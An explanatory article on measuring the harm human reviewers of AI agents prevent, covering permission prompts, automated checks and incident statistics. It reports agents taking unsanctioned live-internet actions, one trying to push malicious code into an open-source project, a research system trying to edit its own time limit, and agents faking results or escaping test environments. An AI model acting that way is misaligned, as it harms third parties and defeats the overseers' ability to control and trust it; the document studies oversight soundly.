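# Measuring what human reviewers of AI actions prevent

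## Why does successful oversight leave no record, and what would it mean to measure it?

In human oversight of AI agents, reviewers can approve, check, stop or reverse actions such as running commands, moving data or changing files. Developers build this oversight into their products, and Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. It is hard to evaluate because its purpose is to prevent harm. People seldom write up a harmful action that a reviewer turned down, because nothing happened, whereas a failed review may result in a deleted database or a leaked file, and an incident report.

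One unusually well-documented success dates from July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most capable AI models, set agents built on seven models a cybersecurity challenge and ran it 122 times. In 10 of those runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. A human maintainer, one of the people who decide which changes to accept, refused it. AISI's investigation found no real-world harm.

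AISI deliberately opened internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task appear to have no legitimate solution. The rate of 10 runs in 122 is therefore not an estimate of how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. Of the 19 actions, 17 came from one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, and most belonged to one sustained line of activity, so they were not 19 separate events.

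The refusal came to light through a security alert. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual traffic leaving a test machine. Staff reviewed the agent's activity, found the proposed code change, and shut down every run within an hour of the alert. AISI had no monitoring built to watch this evaluation as it ran, so it relied on general traffic monitoring. Ciaran Martin, who founded the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that a lack of monitoring was the common failure in that summer's agent incidents.

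Without the alert, the only record would be a thread on the code-sharing site GitHub in which a maintainer rejected a change "for security reasons", and a later reader could not have learned from it that people had just stopped an AI agent. Reuters (2026) reviewed the archived messages and found that Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, had posted a public warning about the code before the maintainer rejected it. Demir thought he was arguing with a human hacker, and at one point wondered whether he was accusing someone wrongly. He learned that it was an AI agent only when AISI contacted him.

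Even after AISI disclosed the refusal, the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, classed the episode in its AI incident monitor as a malfunction that caused harm, which is the opposite of what AISI found. The OECD's entry, *Student Uncovers Rogue AI Attempting GitHub Supply-Chain Attack* (2026), carries the date of the Reuters story, about three weeks after the event. Incident lists like this one start from visible failures. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had by then documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. A refusal gets onto such a list only if somebody later finds out what the reviewer refused.

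### Agents, and the points at which people review them

An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running commands or editing files, rather than only producing text. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes how agents are usually built. A user gives a goal in plain language, a language model turns it into a plan, and connected tools carry out the plan while the model revises it. The user therefore delegates both the task and the judgment about how to do it, and errors can enter at each step from goal to plan to execution. In one of the paper's examples, an automated research system from the company Sakana AI ran experiments that exceeded a time limit, and it tried to edit the code that set the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

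People can review an agent's work before, during or after it is done. Passi and Singh call what people do beforehand steering, in which the user sets the task, constraints and permissions. During the task, people can monitor the agent in real time, and afterwards they can audit its work by reconstructing what it did. A permission prompt is a request, made during the task, that a person approve one action before the agent carries it out. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked for approval of every file change and shell command by default, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*.

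Reviewers in different positions can see and prevent different things. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a 2026 survey of agents, lists seven things that a "human in the loop" may be doing, from setting the goal to investigating an incident, and notes that each comes with different information, delay and workload. In the AISI case, the maintainer saw a proposed change and a discussion before the change took effect, and could prevent it outright. AISI's staff saw the agent's complete activity, but only afterwards, when they could only contain it. Anyone reporting a figure for "what oversight prevents" has to state which of these positions it covers. Permission prompts are the easiest to analyse, since each one is a separate yes-or-no decision.

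### Four outcomes, two of them visible as totals

Here, an action is dangerous if a careful, informed reviewer would stop it, whether or not it would have caused harm. A reviewer either stops or approves each action, dangerous or not, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Reviewer stops the action | Reviewer approves the action |
|---|---|---|
| Action is dangerous | Catch | Miss |
| Action is harmless | False alarm | Correct approval |
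| What an ordinary log holds | Total denials | Total approvals |

The scheme comes from signal detection theory, a framework from the psychology of perception for judging how well an observer picks out a signal from noise. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) applies it to human monitoring of AI systems. A high catch rate, the share of dangerous actions that the reviewer stops, means little without the false alarm rate, because a reviewer who refused every action would catch 100% of the dangerous ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study in which the overseers were AI models, gives the example of an overseer that rejects 99% of errors but also 58% of correct recommendations.

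An ordinary log of approvals and denials identifies none of the four outcomes. It gives the bottom row of the table and leaves the cells above it blank. In symbols, let N be the number of reviewed actions, q the base rate (the share of them that are dangerous), c the catch rate, and f the share of harmless actions that the reviewer stops. Then

denials = N × q × c + N × (1 − q) × f.

The log gives N and the number of denials, which leaves one equation with three unknowns. Suppose a log holds 1,000 prompts and 30 denials. Perhaps 30 of the actions were dangerous and the reviewer denied only those. Or perhaps 20 were dangerous, and the reviewer approved all 20 and mistakenly denied 30 harmless commands. The log would show the same counts in both cases, although in the second the reviewer prevented none of the dangerous actions.

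Later events reveal some review outcomes more often than others. When a reviewer misses a harmful action and it destroys something, people trace the damage back to the approval. After a false alarm, the person whose work was stopped may complain. But when a reviewer catches a harmful action, nobody has a reason to reopen the denied request, and a miss that happened to do no damage looks the same as a correct approval.

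### The quantity to estimate

Gaube and colleagues judge the effectiveness of oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. This reduction is counterfactual because it is measured against a situation that did not occur. For a refusal, that situation is what would have happened had the reviewer not stepped in. Philosophers define harm itself in the same way. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) adopts an account on which a decision harms a person if and only if that person would have been better off without it. Similarly, a refusal averts harm if somebody would have been worse off without the refusal.

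Averted harm is then the harm that would have occurred without review, less the harm that occurred with it. For the part that comes from catches, it breaks into five factors:

**Averted harm = N × q × c × h × s**

N × q is the number of dangerous actions that reached reviewers, and N × q × c is the number the reviewers stopped. The factor h is the chance that a stopped action would otherwise have caused harm, and s is the average severity of that harm. Of the five factors, only N can be read directly from a log.

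The factor h is needed because "dangerous" describes the action as a careful reviewer would see it, and many dangerous actions cause no harm. For example, any reviewer should stop Sakana's system from rewriting its own time limit, but letting it do so would probably just have wasted some computing time. In the AISI case, the malicious code could have hurt people only if they had installed the altered program, and nobody knows how many would have.

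Severity needs a unit, and the scales in use don't have one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) grades real sessions on a scale from 0 to 10, where 0 is a fully reversible action in the user's own workspace, 7 is damage at the level of deleting rows from a live database, and 10 is irreversible harm to a whole company, such as leaking all its source code. The scale is sensible for ranking events, but its grades can't be meaningfully multiplied, because a 10 might be a thousand times as bad as a 5. A lab that wants to use the formula has to convert the grades into money, hours of recovery work or some other quantity that it can add up.

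The formula is exact only if h is the average over the actions that reviewers caught, and s the average over those caught actions that would have done harm. Past incidents have known severities, but they are the actions that reviewers missed, so they may be a poor guide to s. An invented example shows how large the error from using the wrong average can be. Suppose there are 100 dangerous actions, all certain to do harm, of which 90 would do 1 unit of harm each and 10 would do 100 units each. Reviewers stop half of the minor ones and none of the severe ones, because the severe ones are subtle. The catch rate is 45%, and multiplying the 45 catches by the average severity of all 100 actions, 10.9, gives about 490 units of harm averted, when the reviewers averted only 45. If they instead stop only the 10 severe actions, the same method gives 109 units, when they averted 1,000. Whether reviewers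 are better or worse at catching the severe actions therefore deserves as much study as the catch rate.

### Other safeguards, and changes in conduct

The formula counts everything the reviewer stopped, but an automated filter, a backup or a second person would have dealt with some of those actions anyway. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a seminar summary by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, reports that one working group described human oversight as the last layer of risk mitigation and as highly interdependent with the other layers. The marginal value of human review is what it prevents beyond what the other safeguards would have stopped, and this is the number that matters for most decisions about staffing or product design. It equals the formula's result multiplied by (1 − r), where r is the chance that another safeguard would have stopped an action that the reviewer caught.

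The value of r has to come from the caught actions in particular. In Anthropic's controlled study, 1,053 paid testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands planted among their permission prompts, and Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. If human and automated catches were independent, the check would have missed about 11% of the 143 commands that people caught, or 16. It missed only 6, because people tended to catch the commands that were also easy for the software. With no other safeguard, the testers stopped about 14 of every 100 dangerous commands. With the check already running, they would have stopped only about 0.6 more. Six is a small count, and a rerun might give two or a dozen. Anthropic was also testing its own product and had a commercial interest in the result. But the gap between 14 and 0.6 is too wide for either problem to explain.

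The same correction is hard to apply to the AISI case. Had the maintainer accepted the code, AISI's traffic alert might have exposed it within days, in which case the refusal averted less harm. Or a quick acceptance might have left the agent with no reason to produce the traffic that set off the alert. Credit is also difficult to divide. The maintainer might have accepted the code without Demir's warning, but the warning was a comment on a web page and could not have stopped the code unless the maintainer was willing to refuse it. If both people were necessary, the marginal value of each equals all of the averted harm, and adding the two counts that harm twice. A lab will double count in the same way if it totals the "saves" of its first and second reviewers separately.

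The other correction is for prevention that happens without a catch. People who know that a colleague will review an agent's work may write tighter instructions or grant fewer permissions, so the dangerous action never comes up for review. Catches can also lead to repairs. Gaube and colleagues describe a slower layer of oversight in which developers use what monitoring finds to retrain or redesign the system, so that a problem found once does not come back. Both effects lower q, but a count of catches gives them no value, and a review process that worked perfectly by deterrence would have no catches to report.

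Changed conduct can also run the other way. Gusto, one of the companies whose experience Anthropic describes, had engineers so tired of permission prompts that they were moving towards switching the checks off altogether. In that case the review process was creating unreviewed actions, and these would never appear in its own log. Reviewers can also give false comfort, if staff hand an agent wider access because "someone approves everything". The full quantity is therefore

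N × q × c × h × (1 − r) × s + B,

where B stands for the harm that review prevents, or brings about, by changing what people and agents do in the first place. B may be negative. Nothing in the records of individual decisions can reveal it, since it consists of actions that never reached a reviewer. Only a comparison between settings with and without review could do that.

### Compared with what?

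Both (1 − r) and B depend on the alternative to human review, so the value of oversight can only be measured relative to a stated alternative. Similarly, *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* formally defines the harm of a decision relative to a stated default decision.

A lab with coding agents has three obvious alternatives to human review. The first is to let the agent run without any review. Anthropic offers a setting for this but warns against using it outside isolated environments. The second is automated review, in which another AI system screens each action and blocks the risky ones. This has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of Anthropic's subscription plans since August 2026. The third is to restrict the environment the agent runs in. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) found Anthropic's results persuasive as a case against constant approval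 prompts, but noted that the automated check still let through 11% of the planted commands. He would rather run agents where they have no access to data or tools that could do harm if something made the agents misbehave.

The value of the maintainer's refusal depends on which of these alternatives we consider. Compared with a project that accepts every proposed change unread, the refusal prevented whatever harm the malicious code would have done. Compared with a project that has a good automated scanner, it prevented that harm multiplied by the chance that the scanner would have missed the code. Demir checked his suspicion with Anthropic's Claude chatbot before he held firm, so automated review was already involved. If AISI's agents had been able to reach only the few internet sites they needed, the code would never have reached the project, and there would have been nothing to refuse. AISI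 has since begun to build such network controls, noting that in several cases the margin of safety had depended on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

The "no review" baseline calls for the most caution. It gives the largest figure, but few labs would let an agent act on live systems without any check, so the figure informs few real decisions. Automated review is a more realistic baseline for routine commands. It is less clearly so for rare, high-stakes ones, since Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. A restricted environment lowers h for almost every action but also makes the agent less useful, so the comparison should include the lost work as well as the reviewers' salaries.

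### The costs on the other side

Human review takes staff time, delays work and produces false alarms. The staff time is easy to underestimate because each decision is short, but at ten seconds each, 1,000 prompts take nearly three hours. Delay is often the larger problem, since an agent that stops to ask cannot work through the night. Passi and Singh observe that agents lose much of their practical value if users have to review every action. Anthropic reports that users of its automated check in team and enterprise accounts ship about 25% more code changes. That gives a rough idea of how much waiting slows work, though people who chose the feature may well have been more productive already.

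False alarms number N × (1 − q) × f, and since nearly all actions are harmless, even a small f produces many of them. If 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous, a reviewer who wrongly stops 1% of the harmless ones generates about 100 false alarms and at most 10 catches. Some false alarms are only briefly annoying. Others do damage, such as when a reviewer halts a repair halfway through, and Gaube and colleagues list the harm from a mistaken intervention among the things an overseer has to weigh. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* therefore asks that evaluations of oversight measure detection, the quality of interventions, time, mental load and recovery, not just whether an approval button exists.

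Subtracting these costs from averted harm gives a net value, but the costs also change the catch rate. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a finite budget and compares two systems, one that sends its reviewer five actions a day and another that sends five hundred. By the three-hundredth harmless request, the second reviewer is tired and used to clicking "approve", and a malicious action late in the queue goes through. The paper's results come from modelling, not experiments on people, so a lab can't use them to estimate how steep the decline is. However steep it is, if the 495 extra requests are all harmless, N × q stays the same while c falls, so the lab prevents less harm by sending its reviewers more requests.

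## What goes wrong when only failures are counted?

When a lab decides whether to keep, change or drop a review process, the most readily available evidence is usually its list of incidents. This list can mislead in several ways, most of which make human review look less useful than it is.

### Incidents without a denominator

Suppose a lab has five incidents in a year in which a reviewer approved an action that then did damage, and that every dangerous action that gets past a reviewer does damage. Agents might have proposed 10 dangerous actions, of which reviewers stopped half, or 500, of which reviewers stopped 99%. Reviewers prevented 5 incidents in the first case and 495 in the second, but the incident list is the same in both.

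Hollnagel (2018), in *How To Learn From What Goes Well?*, writes that organisations count the times something goes wrong but rarely the times it goes well, which leaves a known numerator over an unknown denominator. In one of Hollnagel's examples, about one blood sample in 2,000 ends up in a tube with the wrong patient's name on it. People analyse that sample but seldom ask how staff got the other 1,999 right.

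Incidents involving AI agents can be divided by the number of approved actions or by the number of dangerous actions. The first rate is easy to calculate and gives the chance that an approved action does harm, but it falls when agents improve, even if reviewers have stopped reading. To judge the reviewers, a lab needs the second rate, but it doesn't know how many actions were dangerous. Public lists of incidents often include neither number. If METR's count of 44 documented incidents doubled in a year, agents might have become worse, or people might be using twice as many of them.

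Analysts find human error in up to 80% of aviation accidents, according to the NASA report *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues, 2019). That figure leaves out the accidents that pilots prevent. Uber considered only the failures in its plans for air taxis. It noted that pilot error was a leading cause of deaths and concluded that the safest course was to reach full autonomy as quickly as possible. Removing pilots would make flying safer if they caused eight accidents and prevented two, but if they prevented a thousand, removing them would cause far more accidents than it avoided, unless the automation could prevent those accidents too.

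### The bombers that came back

Incident lists also select cases by how they ended. The standard illustration is a story about bombers in the Second World War. In the popular version, the American military wanted to add armour where returning planes had the most bullet holes, until the statistician Abraham Wald pointed out that planes hit elsewhere had not come back.

The mathematician Bill Casselman went through the surviving documents and found little evidence for the dramatic parts of the story. He writes in *The Legend of Abraham Wald* that the memoranda contain no advice about armour. The best support for the story is a note published decades later by W. Allen Wallis, a colleague in the same wartime research group, who recalled that the military was inclined to protect the parts with the most hits. The mathematics is real, though, and it is more useful than the legend because it shows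 what an analyst must know to correct a sample like this.

In one of the memoranda, which the Center for Naval Analyses reprinted as Wald (1980), *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*, 400 imaginary planes fly a mission and 359 return. Of those, 240 have no hits, 68 have one, 29 have two, 12 have three and 10 have four. Let q be the chance that a plane survives a single hit, and assume that earlier hits make no difference to it. The 68 planes with one hit are then the survivors of 68/q planes that were hit once, the 29 with two hits are the survivors of 29/q² planes, and so on. If only enemy fire brings planes down, all 160 planes that did not return unscathed must have been hit, so

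68/q + 29/q² + 12/q³ + 10/q⁴ = 160,

which gives q ≈ 0.85. A single hit therefore brings down a plane about 15% of the time.

To find the weak parts, Wald assumed that hits land on each part in proportion to its area. Engines make up 26.9% of the surface but have only 19.3% of the hits on returning planes. If the chance of surviving a hit anywhere on the plane is 0.85, the chance of surviving an engine hit is 0.85 × 0.193/0.269, or 0.61.

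| Part | Share of surface | Share of hits on returning planes | Chance that one hit downs the plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engines | 26.9% | 19.3% | 39% |
| Fuselage | 34.6% | 38.6% | 5% |
| Fuel system | 15.4% | 15.4% | 15% |
| Other parts | 23.1% | 26.7% | 2% |

The fuselage has twice as many holes as the engines, and a hit there is about an eighth as dangerous.

An incident log has the opposite gap from Wald's data, which covered only the planes that survived. The log records the losses but omits the actions that reviewers stopped. Suppose agents propose 200 dangerous database deletions and 6 password leaks, and reviewers stop 180 of the deletions but only one of the leaks. The log would show 20 deleted databases and 5 leaked passwords. From those counts, the lab might well train its reviewers to watch for deletions, although they already catch 90% of them and the training should be about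 leaks.

Wald could correct the sample because he knew how many planes had set out and had an independent estimate of where hits would land. Without that estimate, his method gives only a lower bound on the chance that a plane survives a hit to a given part. A lab knows how many actions it sent for review, but usually has no independent estimate of which kinds of dangerous action its agents propose, or how often. Small samples add further uncertainty. In another of Wald's examples, with 500 planes and 25 losses, the 99% confidence range for the chance that a hit brings down a plane runs from about 6% to 21%. Most labs will have fewer than 25 serious incidents to work with.

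### Judging a decision by its result

After an incident, two biases affect how people judge whether the reviewer should have seen it coming. Hindsight bias makes an event seem more predictable once people know it happened. Outcome bias makes the same decision seem worse when it turned out badly.

Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested the effect of hindsight in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), using a case that resembles human oversight. Participants considered whether a city should pay an operator to watch a drawbridge through the winter in case of a flood. Among those who had to decide in advance, 24% thought a flood likely enough to justify the cost. The other group were given the same background evidence and the same standard, but were also told that the city had gone without an operator and that a flood had followed. In that group, 57% found that the city should have hired one.

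Professionals judging their own field do this too. Robert Caplan, Karen Posner and Frederick Cheney (1991) gave 112 anaesthetists descriptions of 21 cases in which a patient was harmed. Each case had two versions, identical except that the injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. When the injury changed from temporary to permanent, the share of ratings that called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points.

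This bias affects measurement as well as fairness. People label actions as dangerous or harmless after the fact. If they know the result, they will call a command "obviously dangerous" when it wiped a disk and "routine" when the disk happened to be empty. Dangerous actions that reviewers missed are then counted only if they did harm, so the estimated catch rate is wrong. The obvious remedy is to show labelers only what the reviewer saw. The bias also makes reviewers protect themselves, because those who expect blame for every bad result and none for a needless refusal will refuse more harmless work.

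### Why prevention earns no credit

People who prevent problems also tend to be rewarded less than people who clean up after them. The title of Repenning and Sterman's (2001) *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems That Never Happened* comes from an engineer at a car company. In more than a dozen case studies of firms trying to improve how they worked, in industries from semiconductors to oil, they repeatedly found what they call the capability trap. When output falls short, managers press people to work harder. People make time by skipping maintenance and training, and output rises at once. The damage comes months or years later, when nobody connects it with the skipped maintenance, so managers press harder again. One project leader told Repenning and Sterman, "Our [company] culture rewards the heroes," and the firms promoted the people who resolved the resulting crises.

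Repenning and Sterman give an example of managers misreading the evidence. A manager pressures employees to each do six more hours of work a week. They find two hours by taking fewer breaks and four by dropping improvement work. The manager sees a gain of six hours and overestimates the effect of the pressure threefold. Cutting review could look just as good at first, because agents would finish more work in the first week and any extra incidents would come later. The case studies are persuasive about the mechanism, but they can't show how common it is because the firms were not a random sample. Much of the evidence also came from interviews.

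Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending with the presidential vote in US counties over five elections, from 1988 to 2004, controlling for lasting differences between counties and for national swings. Relief spending after a disaster won the president's party about one extra vote per $27,000. Spending on preparedness, such as flood protection, had no detectable effect on votes, even though Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar of it prevented about $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in all. From 1985 to 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

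The standard error of the $7 estimate implies a 95% range of very roughly $1.60 to $13, though even $1.60 is a good return. The $7 is also an average over past projects, and the next project would probably return less if governments had already done the most urgent ones.

It is less clear why voters behave this way. Healy and Malhotra suggest that people can't observe what a disaster would have done without the preparation, but they did not test this. They found that voters rewarded relief paid directly to individuals, but not relief spent on shared benefits such as clearing debris. A preference for direct payments may therefore explain part of the gap. The two explanations are hard to separate with these data because only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals.

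Later research on voters is more encouraging. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a brief on a 2022 study by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, reports that voters want more money for both, but that legislators remain more willing to fund relief than preparedness. WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021) describes research by Michael Bechtel and Massimo Mannino that attributes opposition to preparedness to missing or mistaken information about its advantages, rather than to a lack of experience with disasters. These findings don't necessarily contradict the election results, since people may value prevention when asked about it in a survey and forget it when they vote. If managers are similar, they might pay for review after seeing a credible figure for what it prevents, but an incident list doesn't include one.

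### When luck looks like safety

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, because of a safeguard or luck. Lucky near misses are more misleading. Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* that managers judge them as successes and so feel safer afterward.

In one experiment, students, NASA employees and contractors rated the manager of an unmanned space mission who had cut corners under time pressure, including skipping the investigation of a possible design flaw. Participants read one of three versions, in which the manager made the same decisions but the outcome differed. In one, the mission went well. In another, the flaw caused a problem, but the craft survived because of how the sun happened to be aligned with it. In the third, the craft was lost. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful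 one, and both well above the one who lost the craft. In further experiments, people who knew of earlier near misses chose riskier options than people who did not, because the risk felt lower to them.

Some of that reassurance could be reasonable. If reviewers approve a thousand dangerous commands and none does harm, then h, the chance that such a command does harm, is probably small. A handful of harmless approvals doesn't support the same conclusion. When h is 10%, a reviewer who carelessly approves five dangerous actions has a 59% chance of seeing no damage, and may conclude that reading the prompts is unnecessary. The reviewer's manager, seeing an incident count of zero, may conclude the same. How people interpret near misses also depends on where they work. Design World reports that a later study of NASA, which Peter Madsen co-wrote, found that staff recognised more near misses when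 leaders stressed safety over goals such as efficiency.

### A good record as an argument for cuts

The better a safeguard works, the fewer failures there are to learn from. Holbrook and colleagues point out that if safety means the absence of accidents, a perfectly safe period leaves nothing to measure, and nobody can show that the safety work did anything. They cite an estimate that where one operation in ten million ends in a fatal accident, the effect of a change can take up to six years to appear in the accident statistics. By then, thousands of other things have changed.

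The same arithmetic makes cuts to review look safe. Suppose a team averages one serious incident every two years, then cuts review so much that the rate triples. If incidents occur independently at the new rate, the team still has a 22% chance of having none in the first year. Of ten teams that made the same cut, about two could report after a year that it had done no harm.

The best-known dispute of this kind is over the Year 2000 problem. Many computer programs stored years as two digits and might have treated 2000 as 1900. By common estimates, governments and companies spent several hundred billion dollars on repairs, and 1 January 2000 passed with only scattered failures. A US Senate committee titled its final report *Y2K Aftermath: Crisis Averted*. The economist John Quiggin argued in *The Y2K Scare* (2005) that much of the money had been wasted, and that in many cases it would have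 been cheaper to wait and repair whatever broke.

The quiet New Year can't settle this, because few failures would be expected whether the repairs worked or the danger was exaggerated. Sceptics have better evidence from Italy, Russia and a great many small businesses, which made far smaller efforts than the United States or Britain and also had few serious failures. Defenders reply that these countries and businesses relied less on old, custom-built software and benefited from repairs that software suppliers had already made for everyone else.

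There is also direct evidence that the fault could do harm. In Sheffield, England, a program that the repairs had missed miscalculated the ages of pregnant women until May 2000, and 154 of them received wrong estimates of their risk of having a child with Down's syndrome. Engineers could also test for the fault before the date arrived by setting the clock forward on a copy of a system, and many systems failed this test.

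The repairs to large, old systems such as those in banking were probably necessary, but much of the checking elsewhere probably was not. As with human review, how much the work prevented depends on what it is compared with. The programme prevented a great deal compared with never repairing anything, but the last part of the spending may have prevented very little compared with repairing minor systems as they failed. Judging the whole programme as one safeguard misses that difference.

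### Counting every intervention as a disaster averted

The opposite error is to assume that every denial prevented a catastrophe. In the earlier example of about 100 false alarms and at most 10 catches, a lab that reported every denial as an averted disaster would overstate its catches at least elevenfold, even before allowing for harm that luck or other safeguards would have prevented anyway. Similarly, flight crews deal with a malfunction on about a fifth of flights, but that doesn't mean a fifth of flights would otherwise crash.

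This error can lead to too much visible prevention. Healy and Malhotra note that governments invested heavily in airport security after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and suggest that it may even have received too much attention because voters could see it. A permission prompt is similarly visible. Limiting an agent's access might prevent more harm, but it produces no refusals to count.

Different people gain from each error. Reviewers, safety teams and companies that sell review tools look better if every denial counts as a save, just as consultants who had sold Year 2000 repairs had reason to say they had averted a crisis. People whose work waits for approval look at the failures and see a process that is slow and doesn't work. Companies that sell automation have a similar interest, and Uber's argument about pilots fits it. A lab's management may have both interests if it wants to assure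 regulators that its oversight is effective and also wants to spend less on it. These interests don't make anyone's figures false, but whoever picks the measure should not also benefit from the result, and a lab that publishes a count of interventions should publish its false alarms and known misses next to it.

### What failure counts are good for

Despite these faults, incidents remain the best evidence of what got through. They are real events with known consequences, and using them doesn't require guessing what would have happened otherwise. Even Holbrook and colleagues, who want aviation to study its successes, propose doing so alongside the study of failures.

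For some decisions, a failure count is enough. If an agent deletes a live database because a permission was too broad, the lab can narrow the permission without knowing how many other deletions its reviewers caught. If the lab has decided that it can tolerate one such loss a year and has had three, it has to act, whatever its catch rate. A count of known incidents also gives a minimum for the harm that remains with all safeguards in place, since some harm, such as a quiet data leak, may go unnoticed. That minimum is useful for setting aside money or buying insurance. And if incidents jump from one a quarter to a dozen just after a change in how review works, while the amount of work stays about the same, the lab should reverse the change before studying it.

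A lab cannot use failure counts alone to decide whether to employ fewer reviewers, whether software could replace them, or which of two reviewers is better. Those decisions depend on the dangerous actions that reviewers stopped, and the closest record a lab has of these is its log of denials.

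## What do approval and denial logs show?

Users of Claude Code approve nearly all of its permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93% in March 2026, and Anthropic put it at 97% in August. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks.

Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users approve by reflex. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests. About 48% said they read them carefully, 34% said they skim, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These are volunteers describing their own habits, so the true share of careful readers is probably lower. But good review would also produce a high approval rate if nearly all actions were harmless. If one action in a thousand is dangerous,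 a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of actions.

The fall in denials from 7% to 3% is just as hard to interpret. Agents may have proposed fewer bad actions, or users may have paid less attention. The group of people answering prompts also changed, because Anthropic introduced an automated check called auto mode between the two measurements and some users switched to it. Users denied 39% of plans, so they are willing to refuse an agent. But they may not be looking harder for danger in plans, since a user may reject a safe plan because they want a different design.

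OpenAI has published similar figures for an AI agent that reviews another agent's actions. Its programming agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a restricted environment, and needs approval only for actions that go beyond it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. A separate AI agent reviewed the other 720, approving 713 and denying 7. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. The approval rate is 99.0% of reviewed actions, or 99.93% of all actions if those that stayed in the sandbox count as approved, so anyone comparing approval rates between companies has to check which denominator each one used.

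### Why the denial rate can't give the catch rate

Dividing the earlier equation for the number of denials by N gives the denial rate:

**denial rate = qc + (1 − q)f**

Suppose 1% of actions are dangerous and two reviewers each see 10,000 prompts. One reads every prompt, stops all 100 dangerous actions, and mistakenly stops 200 harmless ones. The other reads nothing and denies 3% of prompts at random.

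| | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions stopped | 100 of 100 | 3 of 100 |
| Harmless actions stopped | 200 of 9,900 | 297 of 9,900 |
| Denial rate | 3% | 3% |
| Catch rate minus false alarm rate | 98 points | 0 points |

The last row shows Youden's J. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) uses it to compare AI models that screen agents' actions, because it doesn't directly depend on how common dangerous actions are. Youden's J separates these two reviewers completely, but calculating it requires knowing which actions were dangerous.

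Reviewers can't have caught more dangerous actions than they denied, so the catch rate is at most the denial rate divided by q, the share of actions that are dangerous. If reviewers deny 3% of prompts and other evidence suggests that 5% of the actions are dangerous, they catch at most 60% of the dangerous ones. A reviewer who has approved the last 2,000 prompts has caught no dangerous actions among them, though there may not have been any.

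A lab can learn much more by reading what its reviewers denied. In a random sample of 50 denials, it should expect about 17 dangerous actions from the careful reviewer and at most one or two from the random one. Multiplying the dangerous share by the total number of denials gives an estimate of N × q × c, the number of catches used in the formula for averted harm. Labellers may be more likely to call an action dangerous if they know a reviewer denied it, so the lab should mix in approved actions and hide the decisions.

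The catch rate is still unknown. The careful reviewer's 100 catches might be all of 100 dangerous actions or a tenth of 1,000. The denials would look the same in both cases, because any dangerous actions the reviewer missed are among the thousands of approvals.

Denials also provide real examples for testing other safeguards. In March, Anthropic reported running its automated check on 52 dangerous actions from its employees' sessions, each of which an employee had denied or somebody had flagged afterwards. The check missed 17% of them. The set excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may well be harder for software to catch too.

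### When a tenth of sessions contain a denial

Companies sometimes cite frequent denials as evidence that a safeguard works. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) reports that auto mode denied at least one action in roughly 10% of sessions at Gusto since mid-May, and calls this "evidence the classifier is doing real work".

Anthropic tested the check on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents and found that it wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. If errors are independent and every action in a session is harmless, the chance of at least one denial in n checks is 1 − 0.996ⁿ, or 9.9% for 26 checks. Gusto could therefore see a denial in about a tenth of its sessions even if its agents never proposed anything dangerous.

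Adding some dangerous actions barely changes the result. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous and the check catches 83% of those, about 11.8% of 26-check sessions contain a denial. If the check breaks and catches none of them, the figure goes back to 9.9%, a difference that anyone watching a dashboard would struggle to notice. The figure also depends heavily on session length. At 100 checks per session, the same false alarm rate would put a denial in a third of sessions, so the safeguard would appear to prevent more simply because agents were running for longer.

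The number of checks in a typical Gusto session is unclear. Auto mode skips file reads and edits inside the project but checks shell commands and web requests, so 26 checks seems plausible for a long session and high for a short one. If false alarms bunch together in a few sessions, it would take more checks to reach 10%. Gusto's false alarm rate may also differ from the one Anthropic measured on its own staff. The 10% figure is no evidence against Gusto's denials being mistakes, but the calculation doesn't show that they were.

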